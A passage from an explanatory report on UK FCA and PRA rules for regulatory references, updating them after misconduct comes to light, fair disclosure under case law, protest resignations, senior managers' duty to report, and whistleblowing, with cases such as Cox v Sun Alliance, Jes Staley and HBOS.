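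The answer to G can be favourable. The PRA gives the example of an employee whose firm took back part of her pay three years ago for lack of care and who has behaved impeccably since. The firm has to disclose the recovery of pay under F, but it can describe her later good conduct under G. If new facts have led a firm to revise an old finding, it may qualify or omit the finding. Any adverse information also has to meet the standards of proof and fairness explained in the next section.

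None of the seven questions covers why the person left, whereas Form C requires the firm to tick a reason. If the invented bank dismissed its chief risk officer after a quarrel over strategy but had made no finding against him, it could answer "no" to E and F. It would mention the quarrel under G only if it thought this relevant to his fitness. The template has no question about any objection he had raised to the bank's own conduct, and although the bank is free to add such material, it has little reason to.

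### How far back the reference goes

Questions A to F cover the period from six years before the request to the date of the reference. For E and F, the firm's finding or disciplinary action must fall within that period. If a hiring firm sends its request on 5 October 2026, the period starts on 5 October 2020. A written warning from December 2020 therefore belongs in the reference, even if the misconduct took place in May 2020.

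Under question G, the matter itself must have occurred or existed during the same period. If misconduct continues over time, the six years do not start to run until the whole course of conduct has ended. So if a dealer manipulated a benchmark rate from 2017 to November 2021, a reference requested in October 2026 should cover all of it, including the 2017 trades.

Question G has no time limit for serious misconduct. The FCA's main test is how important the information still is for judging the person's fitness for the new job, so an old incident may matter for one job and not for another. The firm considers whether the conduct was deliberate, dishonest or repeated, how much loss it caused or risked, and what explains it. A mistake from inexperience is less likely to matter once the person has had training. The firm can also ask whether it would have dismissed the person for the conduct, or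 would refuse to hire them today because of it.

Older misconduct is generally less likely to still count as serious, and the guidance allows a firm to leave out a small, isolated act of dishonesty from many years ago. Two careful firms could well disagree about such a case. The time limits restrict only what a firm must disclose, so it may also choose to disclose older matters that are not serious. If it does, its ordinary legal duties to the former employee still apply, and so does the law on spent convictions, which people generally need not reveal after a certain time.

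### What the firm has to keep on file

A firm must keep orderly records that let it answer questions E and F. The chapter gives no separate retention period, so in effect the firm keeps them for as long as the template may require the answers. If its records do not go back far enough, it should say so in the reference, but the FCA does not want firms to add a standard warning to every reference.

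The record-keeping rule does not extend to question G. A firm does not break the rules on references if it omits something because it has no record of it, provided no other regulatory rule required it to keep one. This weakens the new guidance on breaches without discipline. A manager who speaks informally to the mortgage adviser may write nothing down, and after a few years and a change of manager the bank may have nothing to disclose.

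### Groups, foreign employers and outsiders

A firm that hires from another company in its group need not request a reference if the group's systems give it access to the same information. If it can see only some of the records, it can ask for a reference covering the rest. The FCA made this concession in its final rules after firms called intra-group references disproportionate. The hiring company must still assess the person's fitness.

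When the person leaves the group, the new employer should ask every group company that employed them. The companies may send one joint reference, as long as it shows which facts relate to which employer. If a service company without a financial licence holds the contracts of staff who work for the group's bank, the bank must give the reference. It should get the necessary information from the service company, which has no duty to give a reference itself. The same applies when an outside company has seconded someone to the bank.

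The hiring firm must also try to get references from employers abroad. Local law may prevent them from answering, and both regulators will take this into account if the firm can prove it, for example with a letter from the foreign employer or a legal opinion. The FCA put this into its own chapter in April 2026. The PRA suggests telling the foreign employer that UK rules require the request, specifying the information needed, and collecting whatever the employer can lawfully provide. It also notes that some countries keep public registers of financial staff, although firms do not have to search them.

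A UK firm's duty to give references extends to its foreign offices, so a British bank that employed someone in Singapore may have to give a reference about their work there. A foreign bank's duty covers only people employed by its UK branch and what they did for the branch.

Employers outside the SMCR have no duty to reply under this chapter. The hiring firm must still take all reasonable steps to get a reference, and it should say exactly what it wants to know, because a retailer or a software company will not have heard of the template. The FCA accepts that such an employer may be unwilling to say much. Many have a policy of confirming only job titles and dates, which leaves the hiring firm with little information about that part of the candidate's career.

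Appointed representatives, businesses that sell financial products under another firm's licence, should disclose relevant information about former staff, and the firm whose licence they use must make sure they do. But they do not have to use the template, answer questions A to F or send updates.

### No deals with the leaver

A firm must not make any arrangement with anyone that limits its ability to disclose information under the chapter. The ban covers agreements made at any point in the employment, including settlements reached through Acas, and applies however the employment ends. A firm should not promise to leave out relevant information to get an employee to leave quietly. If it does, it must still give the information to the next regulated employer.

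A firm can therefore no longer lawfully honour an agreement to give a leaver a clean regulatory reference in exchange for resigning. But it still has discretion under question G, so a firm that wants to avoid a dispute can decide, without any agreement, that an awkward incident is not relevant enough to include.

The wording also allows some settlement terms about references. It protects disclosure "under this chapter", which means disclosure to regulated firms and applicants for authorisation, so a bank and a departing trader could still agree what the bank would tell a supermarket that wanted to hire him. The ban concerns only what the firm may disclose about the leaver, and other law determines what he may disclose about the firm.

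### Revising a reference already given

Misconduct in finance often comes to light only after the person responsible has left. A firm must therefore revise a reference if it learns of something that would have changed the reference in a way that is significant for the person's fitness for the new job. It must also do so if it has since made a finding or taken disciplinary action that would have belonged under E or F. The firm has to send the details in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. Typically, the firm confirms after someone has left that they broke the Conduct Rules, and the PRA expects few other cases.

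The draft rules were much more demanding. They would have required a firm to send each revision to everyone who had received the original reference, for six years from the date of that reference. Firms objected to the record-keeping. Since a firm can receive a request almost six years after someone leaves, the duty to update could have lasted until nearly twelve years after the person left. Under the final rules, the duty ends six years after the person's employment ends, and the firm has to update only the current employer, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *FCA and PRA Publish Final Rules on Regulatory References*.

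The six-year limit on updates applies however serious the misconduct is. Once the person has left, the firm also need not disclose anything that happened more than six years before it gave the original reference, unless it was serious misconduct.

A former employer that needs to update a reference must make reasonable enquiries to find out who the person's current employer is. A firm that received a reference from it in the past six years must say, if asked, whether the person still works there. The former employer does not have to give a reason for asking, but a compliance officer who receives the question will probably guess that there is new information about the person.

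### A trader moves, and the bank finds out later

The invented bank employed a certified treasury dealer. On 3 June 2024, a broker that wanted to hire her for another certified job asked the bank for a reference. The bank replied on 24 June, within the six weeks that the guidance then allowed, and answered "no" to questions E, F and G. She left on 30 August 2024.

In September 2026 an auditor checking old trades finds that between February and June 2022 she entered false prices for some of her positions to hide losses. The bank reviews the recordings and the trading system, invites her to comment, and concludes in October that she broke the first Conduct Rule.

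The bank now has to decide whether the reference would have been different. The false prices fall within the six years before 24 June 2024, and a firm about to let someone trade would want to know about them, so the bank must disclose them. If she had only missed a training deadline, the difference would not be significant and the bank could leave the reference as it was.

The bank cannot dismiss or warn someone who has already left, and it is no longer deciding whether to renew her certificate. Its answers to questions E and F therefore remain "no", and it reports the false prices under question G. If the bank uses a clause in her old contract to recover part of her 2022 bonus because of the breach, that counts as disciplinary action, and the bank reports the matter under question F instead.

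The duty to update runs until 30 August 2030, six years after she left. The bank asks the broker whether she still works there, and the broker has to answer. Where she works now determines what the bank must do next.

| Her position in October 2026 | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Still at the broker | Send the broker the details in writing |
| In a certified job at a fund manager | Update the fund manager, which should have asked the bank for its own reference when it hired her |
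| At a software company that never received a regulatory reference | Send no update, and keep the finding for any later request |
| Unknown, despite reasonable enquiries | Send no update, and keep the finding for any later request |

If she is still at the broker, the broker must decide whether it can keep treating her as fit for the job. The bank does not have to write to the broker if she has left, even though the broker employed her based on a reference that turned out to be incomplete.

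Suppose she is at the software company and applies to another bank in 2029. The new bank must ask the invented bank for a reference, since it employed her less than six years before. The six-year period for a new reference runs back from the new request, and the last false price was before that period. The invented bank would therefore have to disclose the matter only if it were still serious. Deliberately hiding losses would probably count as serious, but the bank would have to make that judgement afresh.

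The bank must also consider telling the regulators now. It has no Form C to file because she was not a senior manager, but the PRA expects a firm to report misconduct that the PRA would reasonably want to know about, even if the person has left.

If the auditor had not found the false prices until October 2030, the bank's duty to update the reference would already have ended. By then the bank would no longer be one of her employers of the past six years, so it would not have to answer a new request for a reference either. It could still choose to tell her current employer, at its own legal risk.

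## What a reference may fairly say

A bank that leaves a dealer's dishonesty out of a reference exposes her next employer and its customers to harm, but wrongly calling a dealer dishonest may end her career. The FCA's rules and the general law are meant to prevent both mistakes, but they leave most of the judgement to the firm that writes the reference.

### Verification and the chance to comment

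Under the FCA's *SYSC 22.5 Giving references*, a firm should give as complete a picture of the person's conduct record as possible, but it does not have to disclose anything it has not properly verified. It may give frank opinions if it has taken reasonable care over the opinions and the facts behind them.

In April 2026 the FCA added a test for adverse statements. A firm should have reasonable grounds to believe that the misconduct took place, or that the information is true, and should not rely on unproven allegations or mere suspicion. It does not need enough evidence to win in court. If a bank has a dealer's recorded calls and has heard her explanation, it can report what it concluded, even if a judge might later disagree.

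Fairness normally also requires the firm to have given the person a chance to comment on the allegation. A disciplinary hearing usually meets this requirement, even if it took place years before the reference request. If the firm never held one, it may have to contact the person while it prepares the reference. It must not leave out a relevant allegation just to avoid asking. If the person unreasonably refuses to respond, the firm can still include the allegation.

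The person can comment on the allegation but has no right to comment on the reference itself. The firm must consider those comments when it decides whether and how to disclose the matter, but it does not have to pass them on. A new employer may therefore read that a bank found a dealer dishonest without learning that she denied it.

The chapter does not require a firm to investigate alleged misconduct. The FCA says only that a firm should finish an investigation before the person leaves, wherever feasible, and lists reasons it might want to investigate. These include measuring the damage, finding out who else was responsible, checking whether the senior manager in charge took reasonable steps, and deciding whether to cut or recover pay. A firm can therefore avoid having anything verified to disclose by leaving a suspicion unexamined, so firms that investigate thoroughly end up with more to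 report about their former staff.

### Leaving before the investigation ends

The hardest case is an employee who resigns while the firm is still investigating. If a senior manager resigns at that point, the firm must submit a qualified Form C, but no equivalent rule applies to the reference. The FCA's guidance has long allowed a firm to omit the fact that someone left with disciplinary proceedings pending, because mentioning it implies a concern that the firm may not have established, though the firm could also include it.

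Since April 2026, a firm that believes the leaver committed misconduct should consider including the details. It should take into account:

- whether the suspected misconduct would be material enough to disclose if it were true;
- whether the firm has good enough grounds for its belief to consider the matter relevant to the new employer's assessment;
- whether disclosure would be consistent with the guidance on fairness;
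- how far privacy, employment and other law permits it.

The firm should not disclose suspected misconduct unless it has taken sufficient steps to verify it, but an unfinished investigation does not in itself prevent disclosure. In the FCA's two examples, the firm completes the investigation after the person leaves, or it has already investigated enough to be satisfied that the misconduct happened, even if it has not established details such as the extent of the harm.

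The invented bank's chief risk officer resigned on 8 June while the bank was investigating him. Suppose the bank suspects he ignored two warnings from internal audit, and a building society asks for a reference on 6 July. The FCA would normally expect a reply by 3 August, but the bank has not finished investigating. If the bank has emails in which he acknowledged both warnings, and he has already answered questions about them, it may be satisfied that he failed to act, though it does not yet know how many bad loans resulted. It can then describe the failure under question G and add that it is still working out the loss.

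If the bank's only evidence is an auditor's memory of a conversation, and nobody has asked the chief risk officer about it, the bank should leave the allegation out of the reference for now and ask for his account. If it later confirms the misconduct, it must update the building society, though he may have started work by then. The PRA at least has the qualified Form C when it considers his application, a safeguard that does not exist for certified staff.

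The FCA wrote this guidance in response to a complaint that references were too bland. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) reports that some respondents said the template's questions seemed designed to avoid disclosures that would be awkward for the individual. A handful worried instead that question G was broad enough to let a malicious former employer obstruct someone by including irrelevant material.

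Most respondents to the draft guidance welcomed it, but some asked for more detail and raised concerns about fairness, employment law and the disclosure of unproven allegations. The FCA went ahead, replying that new employers need to know about relevant suspected misconduct and that firms already make such judgements case by case. This does not fully answer these concerns, because the FCA has not said how much checking is "sufficient", so a leaver's prospects depend partly on how cautious the former employer is.

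### The duty of care

The FCA's guidance on fairness builds on a duty the courts had already recognised. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer must take reasonable care when giving a reference for a former employee. Spring had sold insurance, and a careless reference damaged his chances of selling it for another company. The defendants argued that a referee who acted in good faith should be free to speak, and that fear of being sued would deter frank references.

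The Court of Appeal's *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001) quotes Lord Lowry's answer to the fear that some referees would stay silent. He weighed the probable and perhaps irreparable damage to the individual against the mere possibility of such silence, which he called "a spectre conjured up by the defendants". Lord Keith dissented. Firms' comments to the Fair and Effective Markets Review two decades after Lord Lowry's judgment suggest that the fear had some basis. Regulated firms can no longer refuse to give a reference.

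*Cox* concerned the kind of case that the 2026 guidance covers. Sun Alliance suspended a branch manager, Michael Cox, in November 1989 after his staff turned against him. While the two sides were negotiating his departure, a business contact alleged that he had paid Cox's wife for Cox's help with a purchase. The company never investigated the allegation properly or charged Cox with dishonesty. He left in March 1990 with £15,000 in compensation, nearly £6,000 in place of notice and an agreed reference that did not mention the dispute.

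That July, a personnel manager at Sun Alliance told Cox's new employer by telephone that there were doubts about Cox's honesty. The manager implied that the company had suspended Cox over the payments and investigated them at length. The new employer made Cox resign within the month. The Court of Appeal held that the manager had not taken reasonable care to be accurate or fair.

Sun Alliance relied on an earlier case, *Bartholomew v Hackney*. In that case, a London council had stated in a reference that its former head of race equality was suspended on a charge of gross misconduct when he left, and that the disciplinary action then lapsed. The statement was true, and the courts found it fair. The council had kept to a few facts that nobody could dispute, whereas Sun Alliance's manager had implied that there had been an investigation when there had not. The courts judge a reference as a whole,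 because several accurate statements can together create a false impression.

The company also argued that Cox would have lost his new job anyway, because he had admitted that his wife received £250. The court required Sun Alliance to prove this, and the company could not. Cox explained at the trial that the money was for his wife's work on the accounts of a dying friend's business. He had offered to explain this to Sun Alliance around the time he left, but the company did not take up the offer. The FCA's requirement to let people comment is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

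### Relying on an earlier investigation

A reference writer often has to rely on someone else's investigation. In *Hincks v Sense Network* (2018), the High Court considered how far the writer must check that investigation. Sense Network had given a reference for Hincks, a financial adviser. According to Kingsley Napley (2018), the reference stated that, despite his explanations, it was reasonable to conclude that he had "knowingly and deliberately circumvented" an agreed process for getting advance approval. Hincks called the investigation a sham and argued that anyone who gives a negative opinion based on an investigation must first be satisfied that the investigation was fair.

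The court disagreed. Hempsons' *Hincks v Sense Network* reports that the judge saw "formidable difficulties" in making a referee examine the fairness of an investigation that could be months or years old. Farrer & Co's *Employer's Duties* also explains that a referee has to examine it only if there is a "red flag". The judge did not define a red flag, but found none in Hincks's complaints.

The writer must still read the underlying material carefully enough to understand the opinion and be satisfied that it has a proper basis. Blake Morgan's *Writing references* adds that the writer must take reasonable care not to mislead the reader through omissions, implication, nuance or innuendo. The court's practical reasoning applies best to an HR officer opening an old file. It is less convincing on the facts of *Hincks*, because the compliance director who wrote the reference had been involved in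 the investigation.

### Defamation and data protection

A statement that someone is dishonest or unfit for their profession is normally defamatory. The writer of a reference can defend a libel claim by proving that the statement was true or, in some cases, an honest opinion. A former employer can also usually rely on qualified privilege, a defence for statements that the speaker has a duty or legitimate interest in making to someone with a corresponding interest in hearing them. It can protect even a false statement, unless the claimant proves malice, for instance that the writer did not believe it. *Spring* made negligence a more useful claim for many leavers because they only have to prove carelessness rather than malice.

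An off-the-record warning can lead to claims under several of these laws at once. In the High Court case *Peck v Williams Trade Supplies Ltd* (2020), a salesman sued over an email that a commercial manager at one of his customers had sent to his prospective employer. She wrote that her company had officially named him "the worst rep of all time". He alleged that the email had cost him the job, and claimed for libel, malicious falsehood, negligence and breach of data protection law. The defendants pleaded privilege, truth and honest opinion. Two years after the email was sent, the court was still dealing with preliminary issues, such as what the email meant.

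Data protection law generally lets people see the information an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. But the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts employment references given in confidence from the right of access, whether the former or the new employer holds the copy. Either employer may still choose to show the person the reference. The exemption does not cover the rest of the disciplinary file, which the person can usually request, subject to other exceptions, and it does not remove the duty to keep personal data accurate.

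A leaver may suspect that a reference is damaging without being able to read it. Cox's solicitors asked Sun Alliance for copies of the references in December 1991, and the company refused. A court can order disclosure once a claim is under way, but the leaver has to start the claim with little evidence of what the former employer wrote.

### A disputed finding of dishonesty

Suppose the invented bank dismisses its mortgage adviser for entering false incomes on six loan applications. At her disciplinary hearing, she says that the customers supplied the figures and that she believed them, but the bank decides she is lying. When a building society asks for a reference a year later, the bank must disclose the dismissal, because it was disciplinary action for a breach of the Conduct Rules.

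The bank can still choose how to word the reference. It can fairly write that it concluded, after a hearing, that she had knowingly entered false incomes on six applications. It should not hint at a wider fraud that it never examined. The rules do not require it to mention her denial, but doing so would give the building society a fuller account. The human-resources officer who writes the reference should check that the evidence on file supports the finding. If the file shows that the manager at the hearing refused to look at payslips the employee had brought, the officer would be wise to treat this as a red flag, though *Hincks* does not settle the point.

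It is harder to decide what a reference may fairly say if an employment tribunal later rules against the bank. Bradley Jones, a trader at JP Morgan, faced an investigation in 2016 over suspected spoofing (placing and cancelling orders to give a false impression of demand). According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *JP Morgan trader unfairly dismissed*, the bank decided that the orders were not suspicious and later certified him as fit and proper. It changed its policy on spoofing in 2019, reopened the matter and dismissed him. The tribunal found that he had not engaged in spoofing and that the bank had not genuinely believed he had committed misconduct.

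The bank still held that he was not fit and proper. Pinsent Masons reports that the bank said so in a reference, whereas Morr & Co reports only that it made clear that it would say so in any reference. Jon Fisher, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought the tribunal's view did not automatically override the bank's own assessment, but that the bank would have to be "doubly sure" its reference was fair and accurate. The FCA has since added a test under which a firm in this position would have to show reasonable grounds for its belief, which would be difficult after such a ruling.

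In *Mr B Jones v J P Morgan Securities Plc* (2021), the Employment Tribunal ordered an affiliate, J.P. Morgan Securities (Asia Pacific), to employ Jones as a trader, but it did not correct his reference. A Mondaq commentary gives the case as an example of how an employer's position on a regulatory reference can affect an order to take someone back.

### A whistleblower with a warning on file

Suppose a certified lending manager at the invented bank tells the PRA that the bank is hiding bad loans. Three months later, the bank gives her a formal written warning for sending customer files to her home email address. She admits sending them. The bank decides that she broke the Conduct Rule on due skill, care and diligence, so it has to include the warning in any reference it gives for her during the next six years.

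The warning easily passes the tests of verification and comment, because it is documented, she has commented on it and the facts are not in dispute. The reference could still be unfair as a whole. If several colleagues had sent files home and the bank had warned none of them, reporting her warning without this context could make her seem unusually careless. The bank could explain the context under question G, but also mentioning her report to the PRA might put off an employer that does not want a whistleblower. The bank would do better to reconsider the warning itself before anyone asks for a reference.

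The rules on references mainly concern whether she did what the bank disciplined her for. They do not require the bank to show that it would have disciplined her if she had never contacted the PRA. She would have to raise that question under whistleblowing law, which the next section covers.

An employer's stated reason for dismissing someone can turn out to be wrong. According to Personnel Today, United National Bank decided in February 2021 that Daniels, its chief risk officer, was not the right fit. The bank noted his reluctance to do things the board wanted, although he had received an "A" in his appraisal a month earlier. A tribunal later concluded that the bank had dismissed him because of his whistleblowing.

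A complaint about what a firm told the regulator may never get a full hearing. In *Miss S Bharaj v Santander UK PLC* (Employment Tribunal, 2025), the claimant alleged that the bank had reported conduct issues to the FCA and told it that she had accepted them. The tribunal struck out the complaint because earlier proceedings prevented her from bringing it, so it did not decide whether the allegation was true.

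### What the leaver can do, and how long it takes

Neither the mortgage adviser nor the lending manager can appeal to the FCA or the PRA against a reference. Fisher found this surprising given the consequences, and thought an appeal would help employers as well as leavers. A leaver has to use the firm's own process or bring a legal claim.

| Route | What the person has to show | What they may get | Main difficulty |
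|---|---|---|---|
| Comment to the former employer | Why the allegation is wrong or unfair | A correction or different wording | The employer decides |
| Negligence claim | A careless reference caused a loss | Damages | Finding out what the reference said |
| Libel claim | A defamatory statement caused serious harm, and usually malice | Damages | Qualified privilege, and normally a one-year time limit |
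| Data protection claim | The data was inaccurate or the firm handled it unlawfully | Correction or compensation | No right to see a confidential reference |
| Employment tribunal | Unfair dismissal, or retaliation for whistleblowing | Compensation, occasionally a job | A win may leave the reference unchanged |

The mortgage adviser would probably start with an unfair dismissal claim, because her main dispute is with the bank's finding. If the reference exaggerated that finding, she could also sue for negligence. The lending manager could claim that the warning was retaliation for her report. A damaging reference can also be unlawful retaliation, even after employment has ended. The usual time limit for a tribunal claim has long been three months, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six.

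A tribunal decision takes much longer. JP Morgan dismissed Jones in January 2020. The first decision in the Employment Tribunal's *B Jones v J P Morgan Securities plc* (2021) was published in July 2021, and the reasons on remedy in January 2022. Even then, according to City A.M.'s *JP Morgan settles with trader fired over wrongful allegations of market spoofing*, the bank did not pay him the £1.58 million he was due or re-employ him, and the two sides later settled. The order to re-employ him made his award unusually large. According to Morr & Co, compensation for unfair dismissal was normally capped at the time at £93,878 or a year's pay.

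Recent claims can be just as slow. In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms M Urbaityte v Collection Pot Limited* (2026), a whistleblowing claim lodged in September 2024 did not reach a full hearing until May 2026, and the claimant lost. Civil claims can take even longer. Cox waited almost eleven years from the telephone calls to the Court of Appeal's judgment, and a court still had to assess his damages. These are individual cases, not averages, but all lasted far longer than an employer would normally hold a job open.

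A dismissed employee who wins on procedural grounds may gain little. In *Mr P Remillard v JP Morgan Chase Bank N.A. London Branch*, the Employment Tribunal found a 95% chance that the bank would have dismissed the claimant even if the procedure had been fair. Such a finding normally cuts compensation heavily.

Suing can also make a person's record worse. Kingsley Napley's *Credibility of witness evidence justified dismissal under FCA's 'fit and proper' test* (2019) describes the case of Radia, an executive at Jefferies International. A tribunal criticised the credibility of his evidence, and his employer then dismissed him as not fit and proper. Future references would have to include that assessment. The mortgage adviser would run a similar risk if she challenged the bank's finding, because the tribunal might not believe her.

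## When a manager leaves because of what the firm is doing

Suppose the invented bank's chief risk officer has done nothing wrong. In May 2026 he tells the board that mortgage lending is growing faster than his staff can check the applications, and that the bank may be lending to people who cannot afford to repay. He asks the board to slow down, and it overrules him. On Monday 1 June he gives the chair a letter resigning for this reason, and he stops work the same day. Protest resignations like this are the departures from AI developers that attract the most interest, but neither Form C nor the regulatory reference was designed to report them.

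### What the form and the reference would record

The bank must send Form C to the PRA by 15 June. It ticks "resignation", and the FCA and PRA form does not require it to explain that reason or to attach or mention the resignation letter. The best argument for mentioning the letter is the declaration's rule that information should be included if its relevance is in doubt, but directors who are sure they were right to overrule him may have no doubt that the letter is irrelevant.

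The notice would probably not be qualified under the PRA's rule for the functions it approves. The bank has not dismissed or suspended the chief risk officer, and nobody is investigating him. The only other trigger is information that "may affect" the PRA's view of his fitness. Read literally, this could include evidence in his favour, such as his willingness to challenge the board, but a bank is unlikely to read it that way because the other triggers all concern possible faults in the manager.

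Suppose instead that the chair retaliates by opening an investigation in May into why the manager's department fell behind, and the manager resigns before it ends. The form would then be qualified, so the PRA would receive an urgent notice casting doubt on him, possibly without learning that he had raised the alarm. An employment tribunal might later decide that the bank had forced him out, but by then the PRA would have had the bank's version for months.

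The reference would reveal no more, and it goes to his next employer, not the regulator.

### The manager's own duty to disclose

The PRA could still receive the warning under other rules. The most important is Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, which requires a senior manager to disclose "any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* says the manager must volunteer this information. The third Conduct Rule, which covers almost all staff, normally concerns how people respond to the regulator's requests, so a certified risk analyst who resigned over the same lending would usually have no duty to volunteer her reasons to the regulator.

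Managers can usually assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with a matter outside their own responsibilities, but they should ask if they are unsure. The invented bank's chief risk officer is responsible for the controls on lending, so he could not leave this to somebody else. He would not have to tell the PRA if he knew that the bank or another senior manager had already done so. Otherwise, the PRA would expect him to tell a suitable contact in a timely way, with enough detail to show the full implications.

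It is less clear when a manager must report a disagreement with the board. The FCA considers whether the manager could reasonably assume the information would be of material significance to the regulator. It also considers whether a manager who stayed silent had first made reasonable enquiries and analysed the situation. If the chief risk officer believes the bank is breaking the rules on affordable lending, he should almost certainly report it. If he thinks the lending is lawful but unwise, he might reasonably decide that the board was entitled to take the risk.

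The FCA's guidance comes closest to this situation in a passage on UK branches of foreign firms. If the firm plans a significant new strategy for the branch and the senior manager concerned thinks it is likely to break the rules, the manager should promptly inform the regulator. The test is still whether the plan complies with the rules, and a dangerous plan can comply. A manager who is unsure how serious a compliance problem is can discuss it with the FCA before deciding what to do.

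Under new guidance from April 2026, Rule 4 does not require a manager to disclose legally privileged communications, but the duty to report a matter remains even if those communications discuss it. If the bank's solicitors advised that its lending broke the rules, the chief risk officer could keep the advice confidential but would still have to report the lending.

The FCA also expanded its guidance on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which concerns the firm's compliance. A senior manager can now break the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm makes the disclosures it owes the FCA, or that staff and contractors report such matters. The draft called for reports "without delay", but the FCA removed this wording after objections, and the final text calls for prompt disclosure.

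The examples the FCA added under Rule 4 itself are about the manager's own record, including prosecutions, insolvency and, since September 2026, relevant matters in the manager's personal life. None involves a manager the board has overruled.

Rule 4 also covers board directors who are not senior managers, and the PRA considers it particularly important for non-executives. The directors who heard the chief risk officer's warning should therefore consider whether the regulator would expect to know about it. But each may assume that the chief risk officer or the chief executive has already told the PRA.

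### Whether Rule 4 still applies after he leaves

The wording of the rules suggests that the Rule 4 duty to report does not continue after a manager leaves. The FCA applies Rule 4 to an employee who performs a senior manager's function, and under its rules the approval ends when the person leaves the role. The PRA applies its conduct rules only to what people do in relation to a firm that employs them or has them as an approved person. On this reading, if the chief risk officer learned in July from a former colleague that the bank was hiding loan losses, Rule 4 would not require him to report it.

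Leaving does not excuse an earlier failure to disclose. If he knew in May that the lending broke the rules, he should have made sure the PRA heard about it promptly, and it could still take action against him for staying silent. The duty to disclose therefore matters most before a protest resignation, while the manager is still trying to change the board's mind.

Rule 4 also applies to the chief risk officer's replacement, even a deputy who fills the post under the 12-week rule. The FCA considers it appropriate for a departing senior manager to write the handover notes personally. If the chief risk officer describes his warning in the notes, the deputy will have to decide whether to tell the PRA.

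### The firm's duty and exit interviews

The bank has its own duty under Principle 11, one of the FCA's general principles for firms. As worded in FD Capital's *FCA Conduct Rules and Principles*, it requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively and to disclose anything about itself "of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 is almost identical.

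These duties are much wider than Form C. The FCA's guidance gives examples of what firms should report, including an expansion that could significantly affect a firm's risk profile and a significant failure in its systems or controls. The invented bank's lending could fall under either, so a correctly completed Form C would not necessarily satisfy Principle 11. But the people deciding what to disclose are likely to be those who rejected the warning, and they may honestly see the episode as an ordinary difference of opinion.

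A supervisor could ask the chief risk officer directly, rather than through the bank, why he left. The FCA's and PRA's rules on departures do not require such an interview, so the supervisor decides whether to hold one. A chief risk officer's sudden departure is an obvious reason to do so, and supervisors of large banks often know the person already.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also gives the regulators powers to require information from a firm's former officers and employees, so someone who has left may still have to answer questions even if they no longer have to volunteer information. But supervisors are less likely to use these powers if all they have is a form with "resignation" ticked. With routine interviews, they would not have to guess which resignations were protests.

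### Whistleblowing and gagging clauses

If the chief risk officer does not want to rely on the bank or wait for a supervisor to call, he can report it as a whistleblower. SYSC 18, the whistleblowing chapter of the FCA's handbook, binds insurers, investment firms that the PRA supervises, and banks and building societies with assets of at least £250 million. It is guidance for most other firms.

A firm bound by the chapter must have a channel that can handle confidential and anonymous concerns. It must also appoint a non-executive director as its "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee the arrangements, and it must report on them to the board at least once a year. The channel must accept concerns about behaviour likely to harm the firm's financial health, so the chief risk officer could use it even if the lending was lawful. The channel would be of limited use to him, because the board already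 knows what he thinks.

The firm must also tell its UK staff that they can go directly to the FCA or PRA without reporting internally first. Employment law protects workers who do so if they reasonably believe that:

- the disclosure is in the public interest;
- the information tends to show wrongdoing of certain kinds, such as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation;
- the matter falls within the regulator's remit and the information is substantially true.

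A worker can make a protected disclosure after leaving. The second condition could be a problem for the chief risk officer if he believes the lending is reckless but lawful. He could still tell the PRA, but he would have less protection if the bank retaliated.

The Conduct Rules also allow sanctions against individuals who retaliate. The FCA's examples of misconduct include causing significant detriment to a colleague for complying with Rule 4 or using the firm's whistleblowing procedures. A chief executive who cut the chief risk officer's bonus for going to the PRA could personally face regulatory action.

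A settlement agreement cannot lawfully stop the chief risk officer from speaking to the regulator. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. Firms bound by SYSC 18 must also state in every settlement agreement that nothing in the agreement prevents such a disclosure. They may not ask leavers to declare whether they have already made one, or to confirm that they know of nothing that could form the basis of one.

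The bank can still restrict what he says to others through a confidentiality clause covering its commercial affairs and the terms of the settlement. The law protects disclosures to the press only under much stricter conditions. A leaver who has accepted a large payment may also stay quiet about matters the clause does not bind him on, because he would rather not test its limits.

### The fine on Jes Staley

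The regulators' best-known action over the treatment of a whistleblower concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter criticising a recently recruited senior executive and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, but he later resumed the search, mistakenly believing he had clearance. The team sought help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

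In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430, after a discount for settling early. They found that he had broken the Conduct Rule on due skill, care and diligence. Because the letter criticised him, he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity, and he remained chief executive. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000 and had to report to the regulators on its whistleblowing arrangements.

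The case showed that a chief executive could face a personal penalty for trying to unmask a whistleblower, though some critics thought the fine was too small to deter someone on his pay. The decision is less reassuring for a chief risk officer, who usually cannot be anonymous because only a few people at a bank could have written a detailed account of an argument between its board and its head of risk.

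### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the bank formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, until he lost his job in late 2004. HBOS attributed his departure to a reorganisation of its risk functions, but Moore believed the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for challenging the bank. Unlike someone who resigns in protest, Moore did not choose to leave, but his case raises the same question of what the regulator learns about the employer.

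Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 with a payment and a confidentiality clause. HBOS needed a government-supported rescue in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over in January 2009. The following month the House of Commons Treasury Committee published written evidence in which Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and had a culture that discouraged challenge. Crosby was by then deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time. He denied the allegations and resigned from the FSA the next day.

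The FSA had known about the dispute since December 2004. It said in February 2009 that its own assessments had already found weaknesses in the group's controls and risk functions. HBOS commissioned the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations, and KPMG found that the bank's changes to its risk functions were appropriate. The FSA accepted this conclusion. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so was not independent.

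Some of today's rules already existed in 2004, at least in outline.

| Matter | In 2004 | Now |
|---|---|---|
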